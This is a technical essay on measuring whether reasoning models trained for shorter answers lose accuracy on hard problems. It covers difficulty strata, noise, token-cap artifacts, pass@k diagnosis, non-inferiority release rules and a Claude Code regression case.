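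Kim and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning improves accuracy on easier problems at the expense of the hardest. The averages don't support this, since accuracy rose slightly in the two lowest groups. Those rises aren't evidence of improvement, because the same 256 answers determined both a problem's group and its old score. When scores are near zero, this can create a false gain of up to about 0.4 points. Accuracy in the lowest groups seems to have hardly changed.

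The case for harm depends on 18 problems in MATH-500 that the old model solved between one and four times each in 256 attempts. The trained model never solved 3 of them. But an unchanged model would also miss some of these problems by chance. If its true pass rate on a problem were 1 in 256, it would fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, and if the rate were 4 in 256, 2% of the time. If all four counts were equally common among the 18 problems, an unchanged model would fail every attempt on two or three of them, on average, so three is no evidence of a loss.

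The evidence is stronger for one of their distilled models. Distillation means training a model on answers written by a stronger one. The researchers trained the 1.5B model on solutions from QwQ-32B, but only for problems it had already solved at least once, so that it would learn ways of reasoning without learning new mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but it never solved 7 of the 18 problems it had rarely solved before, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Of the 34 problems it had previously solved between 5 and 16 times, 10 moved to a lower group, compared with about three expected by chance. With DeepSeek's own distilled model, which had trained on about 800,000 solutions, only 2 of the 18 and none of the 34 moved to a lower group.

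A model can gain 8 points on average and still stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally. A problem solved at most four times in 256 can't lose more than 1.6 points of pass rate, so a user who gets one answer would never notice the loss, though one who samples hundreds of answers and checks them automatically might.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran published reasoning models under common conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 9.0 points higher on pass@1 than the distilled DeepSeek model it came from, but only 0.2 points higher on pass@10. Across three models trained this way and three competitions, the change in pass@10 ranged from −3.6 to +2.2 points. These independent results fit Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the training mostly makes a model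 more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but they don't show a consistent loss on the rest.

### L1 against two old models

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 to follow length requests in its prompt, such as to think for a given number of tokens. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward that encourages the model to be brief while meeting the requested length. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two versions, L1-Exact and L1-Max, with DeepSeek's distilled model, R1-Distill-1.5B. They found that neither version did better overall, which they expected because the training had put length ahead of accuracy.

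Aggarwal and Welleck did not start from R1-Distill, however. They started from DeepScaleR, which other developers had already improved. DeepScaleR is therefore the old model in the sense used here, and Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it in the same setup:

| Benchmark | R1-Distill | DeepScaleR | L1-Exact | Change from R1-Distill | Change from DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.9% | 87.8% | 86.6% | +1.7 | −1.2 |
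| AMC 2023 | 71.5% | 76.2% | 70.5% | −1.0 | −5.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.4% | 55.5% | 52.5% | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Minerva | 30.5% | 31.0% | 31.5% | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.7% | 37.0% | 24.4% | −4.3 | −12.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3% | 30.3% | 22.3% | 0.0 | −8.0 |

The evidence for a loss on hard problems relative to R1-Distill is weak. Accuracy fell 4.3 points on AIME 2024 and stayed level on the other year's AIME. Each score is the mean of ten runs, and the standard deviations between runs in 2024 were 4.8 and 3.3 points for the two models, so the fall has a standard error of 1.8 points from sampling alone. But AIME has only 30 problems. If the true change varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed in the earlier examples, the total standard error is about 4 points and the fall could easily be chance.

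L1-Exact scored 1.2 points lower than DeepScaleR on MATH-500 and an average of 10.3 points lower on the 60 AIME problems. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the AIME loss is about 4 to 16 points. The AIME loss is 9 points larger than the MATH-500 loss, with an interval of about 3 to 15 points. A ceiling effect on MATH-500 doesn't explain the difference, because L1-Exact's drop on the item response scale is still about five times as large on AIME. L1-Max lost a similar amount on AIME, 9.3 points in each year, but it also lost 3.1 points on MATH-500.

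This is good evidence that L1 is worse than its predecessor on competition problems, and comparing it with the wrong predecessor would have hidden most of the loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length reward, since continued training could have changed the model in other ways. It also doesn't show that the loss is permanent. L1's accuracy depends on the length requested in the prompt, so it might solve some of those problems again if asked for a longer response.

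Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, does not fit the pattern. All three models solve less than a third of it, yet L1-Exact loses no accuracy on these problems, perhaps because the models fail them for lack of knowledge.

Because these comparisons use a common setup, they are much more reliable than comparisons of scores from different papers. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Changing the sampling temperature moved some models' scores by up to 15 points.

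### Length and partially solvable problems

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, argue that the hardest problems show little about how reasoning length affects accuracy. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and divided the problems by pass rate into hard (up to 25%), partially solvable (25–75%) and easy (over 75%). On partially solvable problems, accuracy was highest for answers about as long as the average correct answer, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on easy problems and low at every length on hard ones. Three models from other families showed broadly the same pattern, though less clearly in places.

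Floor and ceiling effects explain part of this pattern. If an unusually short answer has a third of the normal odds of being correct on every problem, accuracy falls from 50% to 25% on a partially solvable problem, but only from 95% to 86% on an easy one and from 10% to 4% on a hard one.

The peak also results partly from how He and colleagues measured length. They measured each answer's length relative to the correct answers to the same problem, so correct answers cluster around zero by definition. If wrong answers vary more in length, accuracy will peak near zero even if length has no influence on it.

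Training gives better evidence because it changes length deliberately. The researchers trained each Qwen3 model with a plain length penalty and grouped MATH problems by the original model's pass rate. Answers became shorter in every group. Accuracy changed little on the hardest problems and fell slightly on some of the easiest. It rose on many problems with pass rates between 25% and 50%, including some whose answers became much shorter. The researchers suggest that longer answers to these problems often abandon a correct line of reasoning. When they rewarded length instead, answers to partially solvable problems got longer without a consistent gain in accuracy.

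He and colleagues show these results only as heat maps, without group averages or margins of error, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. They also don't say whether they grouped the problems using the same answers that they used to score the original model. If they did, regression to the mean could account for some of the gains. With dozens of answers per problem, the bias in a group's average should be small, but the measured pass rates of individual problems would still vary considerably by chance. With 32 answers from each model, the number in their main evaluation, a problem whose true pass rate stayed at 40% would typically appear to rise or fall by about 12 points, and one that stayed at 2% by 3 or 4 points. Noise alone would therefore produce the wider spread of changes seen in the middle groups.

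The heat maps show length as a change in tokens, which makes long answers look more heavily cut. *ConPress* (2026) studies how models shorten their reasoning when one prompt contains several questions. It instead uses a *compression rate*, the share of a question's original reasoning that disappears. A cut of 1,000 tokens is a rate of 50% for a 2,000-token answer and 10% for a 10,000-token one. Plotting accuracy against this rate can make comparisons between easy and hard problems fairer.

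The effect of the penalty also depended on when training stopped. The 1.7B model's answers became drastically shorter after about 35 steps, and its accuracy then dropped sharply. The 4B model's answers got shorter and then longer again, and fewer of them contained a readable final answer, although accuracy among the readable ones held steady. The 8B model was more stable. A difficulty breakdown made at one checkpoint may not apply to a later checkpoint from the same run.

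### Where to look for a loss

He and colleagues' results are another reason to divide a hard stratum by the old model's pass rate, and to look first at the problems it solves some of the time. These are scarce in common benchmarks. Their counts imply the following split of MATH-500:

| Model | Hard (up to 25%) | Partially solvable | Easy (over 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68 | 36 | 396 |
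| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 20 | 416 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 23 | 425 |

If the 4B model lost 30 points on each of its 20 partially solvable problems, its MATH-500 average would fall by only 1.2 points. In the earlier example, detecting a 12-point loss took about 50 problems with eight answers each. At the rates in the table, an evaluator would need between 700 and 1,250 problems like those in MATH-500 to find 50 that are partially solvable. Fewer problems would be needed if the evaluator screened a harder collection using a few answers from the old model.

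The hard group is still worth scoring separately. Between 31 and 43 of its problems had at least one correct answer out of 64, so the old model could solve them occasionally and its replacement could stop solving them.

### Gains and losses near a token cap

After these experiments, He and colleagues built CARE, a method that rewards either shorter or longer answers, depending on the problem. It splits the 16 sampled answers to each problem into a shorter and a longer half, and the more accurate half determines which direction the reward favours. If the halves are equally accurate, length has no effect on the reward.

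They compared CARE with ordinary GRPO, with the pass-rate-scaled penalty of Xiang and colleagues, and with DAST, another method that adjusts length to difficulty. The accuracies below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three evaluation runs, and the token counts come from the main run. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Tokens per answer, AIME 2025 |
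|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 46.9% | 51.5% | 24.3% | 12,968 |
| GRPO, no length reward | 92.2% | 51.7% | 53.4% | 27.7% | 9,335 |
| Pass-rate-scaled penalty | 90.7% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 28.0% | 9,013 |
| DAST | 86.8% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 20.7% | 13,973 |
| CARE | 92.3% | 52.2% | 54.9% | 28.4% | 8,455 |

With DAST, one model lost 3 points on MATH-500 and between 12 and 14 on the harder AIME problems, far too much to be noise in the evaluation. But its AIME answers became longer, averaging nearly 14,000 tokens, and many probably hit the test's limit of 16,384. The loss may therefore come from unfinished answers rather than missing steps. It also didn't recur in the 8B model, where DAST raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points on each year's AIME.

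The trained models may also have improved partly because more of their answers finished within the cap. The original model averaged almost 13,000 tokens on AIME 2025, so it too must have hit the cap on some problems. GRPO without any length reward cut that average by 28%, probably because training stopped answers at 6,144 tokens. When the researchers varied the cap, CARE's advantage over GRPO was usually largest at low caps and tended to shrink as the cap rose.

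GRPO is the fairest baseline for judging the length reward, since the training was otherwise the same. CARE's average over the four benchmarks was 2.6 points higher than GRPO's in the main run, but over three evaluation runs the difference was 0.7 points. CARE uses fewer tokens at about the same accuracy, which is useful, but the evidence that it solves more hard problems is weak.

He and colleagues also break down the comparison between CARE and GRPO by the original model's pass rate. Neither trained model supplied the answers used to group the problems, so shared samples don't bias this comparison. On the hardest group in MATH-500, CARE's accuracy differed from GRPO's by −2.7, +1.3 and −0.1 points for the three model sizes. The biggest differences come from tiny groups. For the 4B model, accuracy on partially solvable HMMT problems rose from 56.25% to 81.25%, which is what 18 and 26 correct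 answers out of 32 attempts at a single problem would give.

### Larger models, code and agents

All of these comparisons tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on math problems. Size could matter, because a stronger model may need less written reasoning for the same problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained on GSM8K with a length penalty. Training shortened the 7B model's answers far more than the 1.5B model's. The researchers say the 7B model could still answer correctly with 90% less reasoning, which they attribute to GSM8K being too simple for a model of that size. The result is encouraging for easy problems, but it doesn't show what would happen on hard ones.

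The largest models in the studies described earlier had 14 billion parameters (*CRISP*) and 15 billion (Pardinas and colleagues), and their results on AIME 2025 went in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues' result on programming problems is a single average, which could hide a loss on the hardest ones. Zhang and Long studied agents, but they tested added instructions, not training. A developer can't tell from any of these results what training for brevity will do to a large coding agent on its longest tasks.

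### The results side by side

The table gives changes in percentage points from the old model to the new one. The last column covers only noise in the evaluation. Repeating an evaluation can't show whether a second training run would produce the same model.

| Study and change | Grouping | Model size | Change on easy problems | Change on hard problems | Noise ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
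| Chen and colleagues, training on level 3 | Rubric applied by a language model | 3B | +0.5 on level 1 | −3.5 on level 5 | No, the fall is about one standard error |
| Chen and colleagues, training on level 3 | Same | 7B | 0.0 on level 1 | +4.5 on level 5 | No |
| Kim and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Old model's pass rate | 1.5B | +36.6 at pass rates of 25–50% | +0.6 at pass rates below 2% | For the large gain only |
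| Hochlehnert and colleagues, L1-Exact against R1-Distill | Benchmark | 1.5B | +1.7 on MATH-500 | −4.3 and 0.0 on AIME | No |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, L1-Exact against DeepScaleR | Benchmark | 1.5B | −1.2 on MATH-500 | −12.6 and −8.0 on AIME | Largely, with both years pooled |
| He and colleagues, plain length penalty | Old model's pass rate | 1.7B to 8B | Near zero, slightly down | Near zero, with gains on partially solvable problems | No, and the groups may share samples with the scores |
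| He and colleagues, DAST | Benchmark | 4B | −2.8 on MATH-500 | −12.4 and −14.1 on AIME | Yes, but the token cap may be the cause |
| *CRISP*, request for concision | Benchmark | 14B | +3.3 on MATH-500 | −1.2 and −6.3 on AIME | No |
| Peng and colleagues, plain length penalty | Benchmark | 1.5B | −5.1 on GSM8K | +1.4 on AIME | For the loss on easy problems only |

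## Finding the cause of a loss and deciding whether to release

A drop on the hard stratum that is too large to be noise can still have several causes. DAST's losses on AIME, for instance, may have come from answers that ran out of tokens, in which case the model lost no mathematical ability. Four checks help an evaluator find the cause, and it makes sense to run the cheapest first:

| Check | Cost | If accuracy recovers | If it doesn't |
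|---|---|---|---|
| Look for cut-off and misread answers | None, with saved answers | The test produced the loss | The new model does worse at these settings |
| Raise the cap or ask for longer reasoning | One more run of both models | The ability is there, but the model stops too early to use it | Unclear, since the request may not suit the model |
| Compute pass@k with a large k | Dozens or hundreds of answers per problem | The model can still find the solution but rarely does | The solution is very rare or gone under this way of sampling |
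| Retrain the new model briefly | A training run and another test | Training suppressed the ability without erasing it | The ability may be gone, or the retraining was of the wrong kind |

### Answers that the test cut off or misread

Errors of this kind can change a score by more than 35 percentage points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. A 256-token cap cut off 59.2% of answers, and the model scored 51.55%. A 512-token cap cut off 3.0%, and the model scored 92.04%. Verma then graded a single set of answers using three rules for finding the final number in the text, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

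The saved answers also show how much of a loss such errors could explain. Suppose 2% of the new model's answers to hard problems hit the cap or caused the grader to fail. Marking all of them correct would raise its score on those problems by 2 points, so at least 10 points of a 12-point loss need another explanation. *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of graph problems, reports these failures by difficulty. On its hard problems, 2.1% of answers hit the cap, and the grader could not extract a final answer from another 1.2%. The researchers conclude that such failures can't explain the gaps between systems. For one gap of 3.8 points on the hard set, this holds only narrowly, since the two failures together could account for up to 3.3 points.

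Raising the token limit helps only the answers that reached the old limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. In a chemistry experiment, 41.8% of its answers broke off before the reasoning was complete, nearly all of them at the token limit. In an experiment on GSM8K, 55.1% broke off, but only 0.4% had reached the limit. The rest ended because the model produced its end-of-answer marker too soon. A model trained for brevity is more likely to fail in this second way, so the evaluator should check why each answer ended before rerunning the test with a higher limit.

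### Asking for longer reasoning

If the new model's answers end well below the cap, the evaluator can raise the model's effort setting, ask for longer reasoning in the prompt, or append "Wait" when an answer ends and let the model continue. The old model needs the same change, because longer reasoning may improve its answers too.

If the new model's accuracy recovers, the developer can repair the loss by changing a default, but this gives up some of the token savings. Suppose the old model averages 12,000 tokens on hard problems and the new one averages 7,000 but needs 11,000 to match the old one's accuracy. The real saving on hard problems is then 8%, not 42%.

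If accuracy doesn't recover, the model may still have the ability, because models respond very differently to different requests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems without training it. Starting every answer with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered it to 4.5%, although a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning uses that word nearly six times per answer and scores 19.3%. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), some other openings made a model write about twice as much as a successful reasoning cue did, but gave lower accuracy than no cue.

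The right amount of extra reasoning also depends on difficulty. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best reasoning budget on MATH-500 was about 1,000 tokens for level-1 problems and 7,500 for level-5 problems, and very long reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The evaluator should test several budgets and examine the results for each stratum separately.

Asking a model to reason longer may restore only part of the lost accuracy, even when it helps. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studies models whose reasoning gets shorter when the prompt contains a lot of other text. Adding "Wait" narrowed the accuracy gap caused by the extra text. But when the researchers removed that text and added "Wait" to the same partial solutions, the models checked their work for longer and reached better answers. None of these experiments used a model trained for brevity, so how well such models respond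 to a request for longer reasoning is still unknown.

### Sampling many answers

Pass@k with a large k makes losses look smaller, which is a drawback for measuring them, but it can help diagnose their cause. If a problem's pass rate falls from 40% to 5%, its pass@64 falls only from nearly 100% to 96%. If the pass rate falls to zero, pass@64 falls to zero too. So if pass@1 falls a lot but pass@64 barely changes, the new model can still solve the problems but does so less reliably.

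The evaluator should compute pass@k on the problems with an apparent loss, using fresh answers from both models. The average over the whole stratum could recover even if the new model still fails these problems, because it may solve different ones. The problems must also have correct answers that are hard to guess, because a model is likely to guess an easy one in many attempts.

The reverse pattern, with a steady pass@1 and a lower pass@k, suggests that training has removed some of the rarer ways to a solution. *RoRecomp* (2025) describes a method of training for brevity that fills most training batches with short correct answers and long wrong ones. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the changes were:

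| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.2% → 48.2% | 74.1% → 72.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 61.8% → 60.8% | 80.8% → 79.0% |

The drops in pass@32 are small and are reported without error margins. The gain in pass@1 is also uncertain, because the paper's main results list the original 1.5B model at 47.0%, which would reduce the gain from 3.0 points to 1.2. *DeepCompress* (2025) offers some support for the pattern. Among one model's answers, the shorter ones did better at pass@1, but the longer ones usually overtook them as k grew. If that relation is causal, training for brevity could make a model lose some solutions it finds only occasionally.

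Pass@k can't prove that an ability is gone. A problem with no correct answer in 256 attempts may still have a pass rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how the evaluator samples. In tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the original model solved 61.6% of problems at k = 256, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 61.4%. The researchers then had the original model generate each answer but used the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the original's, about 4% of the time. This combination solved 67.5%. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understated how useful its token choices could be.

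### Retraining the model briefly

The best evidence that reasoning can look lost and still be recoverable comes from *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026), which trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The study trained each copy using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the model's original parameters fixed. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 held-out problems from MATH-500.

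Sheikh next trained both copies for 20 updates on unrelated material, at three times the earlier learning rate. After training on everyday instructions, the copy trained earlier on repeated solutions scored 59.3% and the other scored 94.7%. After training on puzzles that rewarded bare answers, the scores were 22.5% and 94.8%, and the median answer lengths were 103 and 1,294 tokens.

The attempts to restore the lost accuracy gave very different results:

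| Attempt | After instruction training | After bare-answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Append "Wait" up to eight times | 41% of the gap closed | 6.5% |
| 20 updates on the format of reasoning | 98% | 97% |

For the format updates, Sheikh used the original model's reasoned answers to chat prompts that contained almost no mathematics. Five updates on new mathematics problems, 160 examples in all, also closed 98% of the gap after instruction training. The undamaged copy barely changed when trained on the same problems, so the recovery was not a general benefit of extra training.

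By a criterion Sheikh set in advance, the weak response to "Wait" counted as evidence of lost competence. But the retraining results showed that nearly all of the ability was recoverable. An evaluator who ran only the "Wait" test, which takes less work than retraining, would have wrongly concluded that most of the ability was gone.

This setting differs from brevity training. Sheikh's models had no length penalty, and the damage came from repeated solutions followed by unrelated training. The copy that had seen each solution once was unharmed even after the bare-answer stage. The original parameters stayed fixed, so they still held the reasoning ability. Sheikh did not test full fine-tuning, which changes them. The original model could also solve 94.7% of the test problems before any of this training, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems that a model can only just solve. Finally,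 examples of full reasoning would probably undo both the loss and the savings in a model trained for brevity, because they would lengthen its answers.

The amount of training since the loss may also matter. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a network on data that omitted some of the rules it had learned. Early in fine-tuning, the network could relearn most of the suppressed rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the forgetting of facts into a reversible loss of access and a slow, permanent erosion. A developer who suspects that an ability has been suppressed should therefore test several checkpoints from the training run and compare how quickly each relearns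 the ability with how quickly an untrained network learns it.

The release decision should depend on accuracy at the settings users will have, because users don't benefit from an ability that the released model doesn't use. The developer can use the diagnosis to decide what to repair, perhaps with a higher default effort or a penalty that shrinks on difficult problems.

### A rule for release

A *non-inferiority* rule makes the earlier test for an acceptable loss a condition for release. The developer sets a limit on the loss in accuracy, called the margin, for each stratum it wants to protect. The new model passes only if, in every one of these strata, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy is above the negative of the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when a new model has practical advantages, such as lower cost, and only has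 to be about as accurate as the old one.

Many developers use a weaker rule and release the model if the test finds no significant drop. The table compares the two rules for a margin of 5 points, 95% intervals and eight answers per problem, with the same noise assumptions as the earlier sample-size calculations.

| Hard problems in the test | Chance of releasing a model that is 10 points worse: "no significant drop" | The same: non-inferiority | Chance of releasing an equally good model: non-inferiority |
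|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 100 | 8% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 82% |

The weaker rule is easiest to pass when the test is small, so developers benefit from testing less. Under the non-inferiority rule, a developer with a good model has a reason to test more. The drawback is that this rule often blocks acceptable models when the test is small.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) found in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that the rules differ greatly when there are many strata. They simulated 32 strata of 512 examples each, with a margin of 2 points and a new model that was 2.2 points worse in one stratum. A rule that released the model unless it detected harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority rule. The loss was only slightly over the margin, so a test for significant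 harm could not have caught it reliably. Correcting for 32 tests made detection even less likely because it required stronger evidence of harm in each stratum.

The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction for a single new model. A model whose true loss exceeds the margin in one stratum can be released only if it passes the test for that stratum, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with 95% intervals, however many other strata there are. Extra strata make it harder for a good model to pass. If it has an 82% chance of passing in each of five independent strata, it passes all five less than 40% of the time.

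Zhang, Wu and Qian also tried their rule on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. With 35 to 37 test images per digit, a cautious interval and a margin of 3 points, every candidate failed, including a group that averaged above 95% when the old network averaged 94.8%. Keeping the old network in these cases is the right default, but a developer who wants to release an improvement has to plan a large enough test.

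### Who sets the margins and weights

Setting a margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, so the people who trained the new model shouldn't do it alone. Someone responsible for the users should help set it, and should see how many extra failures it allows. If a product receives 20,000 hard requests a day, a 5-point margin allows 1,000 more failures a day.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases the margin on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and uses 2 points for its own accuracy comparisons. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses either half the benefit that an existing method provides or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. Half the benefit is a sensible margin for reasoning models. If reasoning at full length adds 12 points on hard problems compared with answering at once, a shorter-reasoning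 model could lose at most 6 of them. Twice the standard error is risky for a release decision, because a noisier test would allow a larger loss. With a standard error of 6 points, the margin would be at least 12.

A margin limits how much any protected group of users can lose, even when the weights described earlier would let a large gain for another group make up for the loss.

Small accepted losses can also add up. Five releases that each lose 3 points on hard problems lose 15 points in total, though each is within a 5-point margin of the one before. To prevent this, the developer can compare every release with one fixed older model, or limit the total loss across releases.

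### When savings justify a loss

Refusing every loss on hard problems would also be a mistake, because shorter answers have real value. The 7-billion-parameter model in *RoRecomp* shows what a developer might be offered:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 40.4% | 33.3% |
| Tokens per answer on AIME 2025 | 14,885 | 3,539 |
| Tokens per correct answer on AIME 2025 | 36,800 | 10,600 |

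On AIME 2025, the trained model can produce about four answers with the compute the original model uses for one. If a program can check the answers, a user can take the first correct one and will often be better off with the trained model. If nobody can check them, the user gets seven more wrong answers per hundred hard problems, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 30 problems. Speed also matters, because a person may give up on an answer that takes ten minutes.

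*Confidence Is Not a Promise* distinguishes an efficiency gain from a trade of accuracy for lower resource use. A method has an efficiency gain only if its outcome is non-inferior and it uses clearly less of some resource. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, the *RoRecomp* model does not qualify even on its average over six benchmarks, which fell from 63.0% to 60.8%. A developer might still release it alongside the old model as an option that uses fewer resources, so that users with hard problems can choose between them. Making it the default is a bigger step, because many users never change a default.

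### The Claude Code case

Two changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how such decisions can go wrong. Anthropic describes both in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default. Anthropic had knowingly accepted a small loss, and it now calls that the wrong tradeoff.

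The second change was a new line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, which was about to be released, wrote more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this made it better on hard problems but also used more tokens. The new line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regressions, and shipped it on April 16.

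While investigating complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a 3% drop in overall quality, but Anthropic reports the figure only for that evaluation.

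Anthropic published no breakdown by difficulty, so the case shows a gap in test coverage but doesn't prove a loss on hard problems. The drop could have been spread evenly or concentrated on a particular kind of task. Anthropic also gave no margin of error and didn't say whether 3% meant percentage points. If the drop was 3 percentage points, a test under the earlier assumptions would need nearly 800 problems, with eight answers each, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A separate bug deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions between March 26 and April 10, which made the complaints harder to trace.

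Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence. If it also reports results on hard tasks separately, it will be more likely to catch a loss that an average hides.

### A one-page report

A reader can judge a comparison only if the report states how the evaluator made it. Verma recommends reporting the token cap, the distribution of answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the cap and the stopping rules. The report should also name the software that runs the model. Verma cites a survey in which the same model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs.

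The report should also say how it counts unfinished answers. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves them out of its accuracy figures. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems and runs out of tokens on 20, leaving those 20 out gives an accuracy of 75% instead of 60%. A useful check from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) is to confirm that both conditions produce readable answers at similar rates before comparing their accuracy.

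The following report uses the 500-problem example, with the other details invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change under test | Length penalty in the last round of training, same prompt for both models |
| Problems | 400 easy and 100 hard, all newer than both models' training data |
| Difficulty grade | Failure rate of eight reference models, with neither tested model among them |
| Margins | 2 points on easy problems and 5 on hard ones, agreed with the product team before the run |
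| Sampling | Eight answers per problem from each model, same temperature, software and week |
| Token cap | 32,000, the same as for users |
| Grading | Cut-off and unreadable answers count as wrong, with 100 verdicts per model checked by a person |
| Intended use | 20% hard requests, equal harm from errors, weighted change +0.8 (−1.2 to +2.8) |
| Diagnosis | A request for longer reasoning raises the new model to 36% on hard problems and leaves the old one at 40% |
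| Decision | Keep the old model as the default and retrain with a weaker penalty |

| Result | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new pass rate | 90%, 94% | 40%, 28% |
| Change and 95% interval | +4.0 (+2.0 to +6.0) | −12.0 (−17.9 to −6.1) |
| Within the margin? | Yes | No |
| Problems the old model never, always solves | 6, 290 | 35, 10 |
| Cut-off answers, old and new | 0.1%, 0% | 1.0%, 0% |
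| Unreadable answers, old and new | 0.2%, 0.3% | 0.5%, 0.9% |
| Median tokens, old and new | 900, 500 | 11,000, 6,500 |
| 95th percentile of tokens, old and new | 2,400, 1,300 | 26,000, 15,000 |

### When the hard stratum becomes a target

Once developers know that a release depends on the score on a particular set of hard problems, they may train on similar problems or pick the checkpoint that scores best on that set. The score can then rise while accuracy on other hard problems falls.

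This can happen even if no problem leaks into the training data. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a developer with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, who released any candidate that passed. Each had less than a 5% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Real checkpoints resemble one another more than the simulated ones, so the true rate would probably be lower. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of candidates reduced the share of trials in which any candidate passed to 3.0%. It is simpler to choose one candidate with a separate set of development problems and test only that one on the release set. If it fails, the repaired model needs to be tested on new problems.

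The release set should stay private, and the evaluator should replace part of it regularly. Using the same reference models to grade the difficulty of the new problems keeps the strata comparable. Running the old model on both the retired and the new problems shows whether the difficulty has shifted.

A published hard set is still useful alongside a private one. Suppose a new model gains 6 points on the published hard problems and loses 4 on private problems of the same grade, each with a standard error of 3 points. The two changes differ by 10 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 18.3, which is good evidence that the developer has fitted the model to the published set.

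Outsiders can't check a private problem set for wrong answer keys or badly chosen problems, and anyone who tests a model through its developer's API sends the developer the questions. After retiring a batch of problems, the evaluator can publish it with the answer keys and both models' answers. Others can then check the earlier decisions, and the next test doesn't become easier to game.
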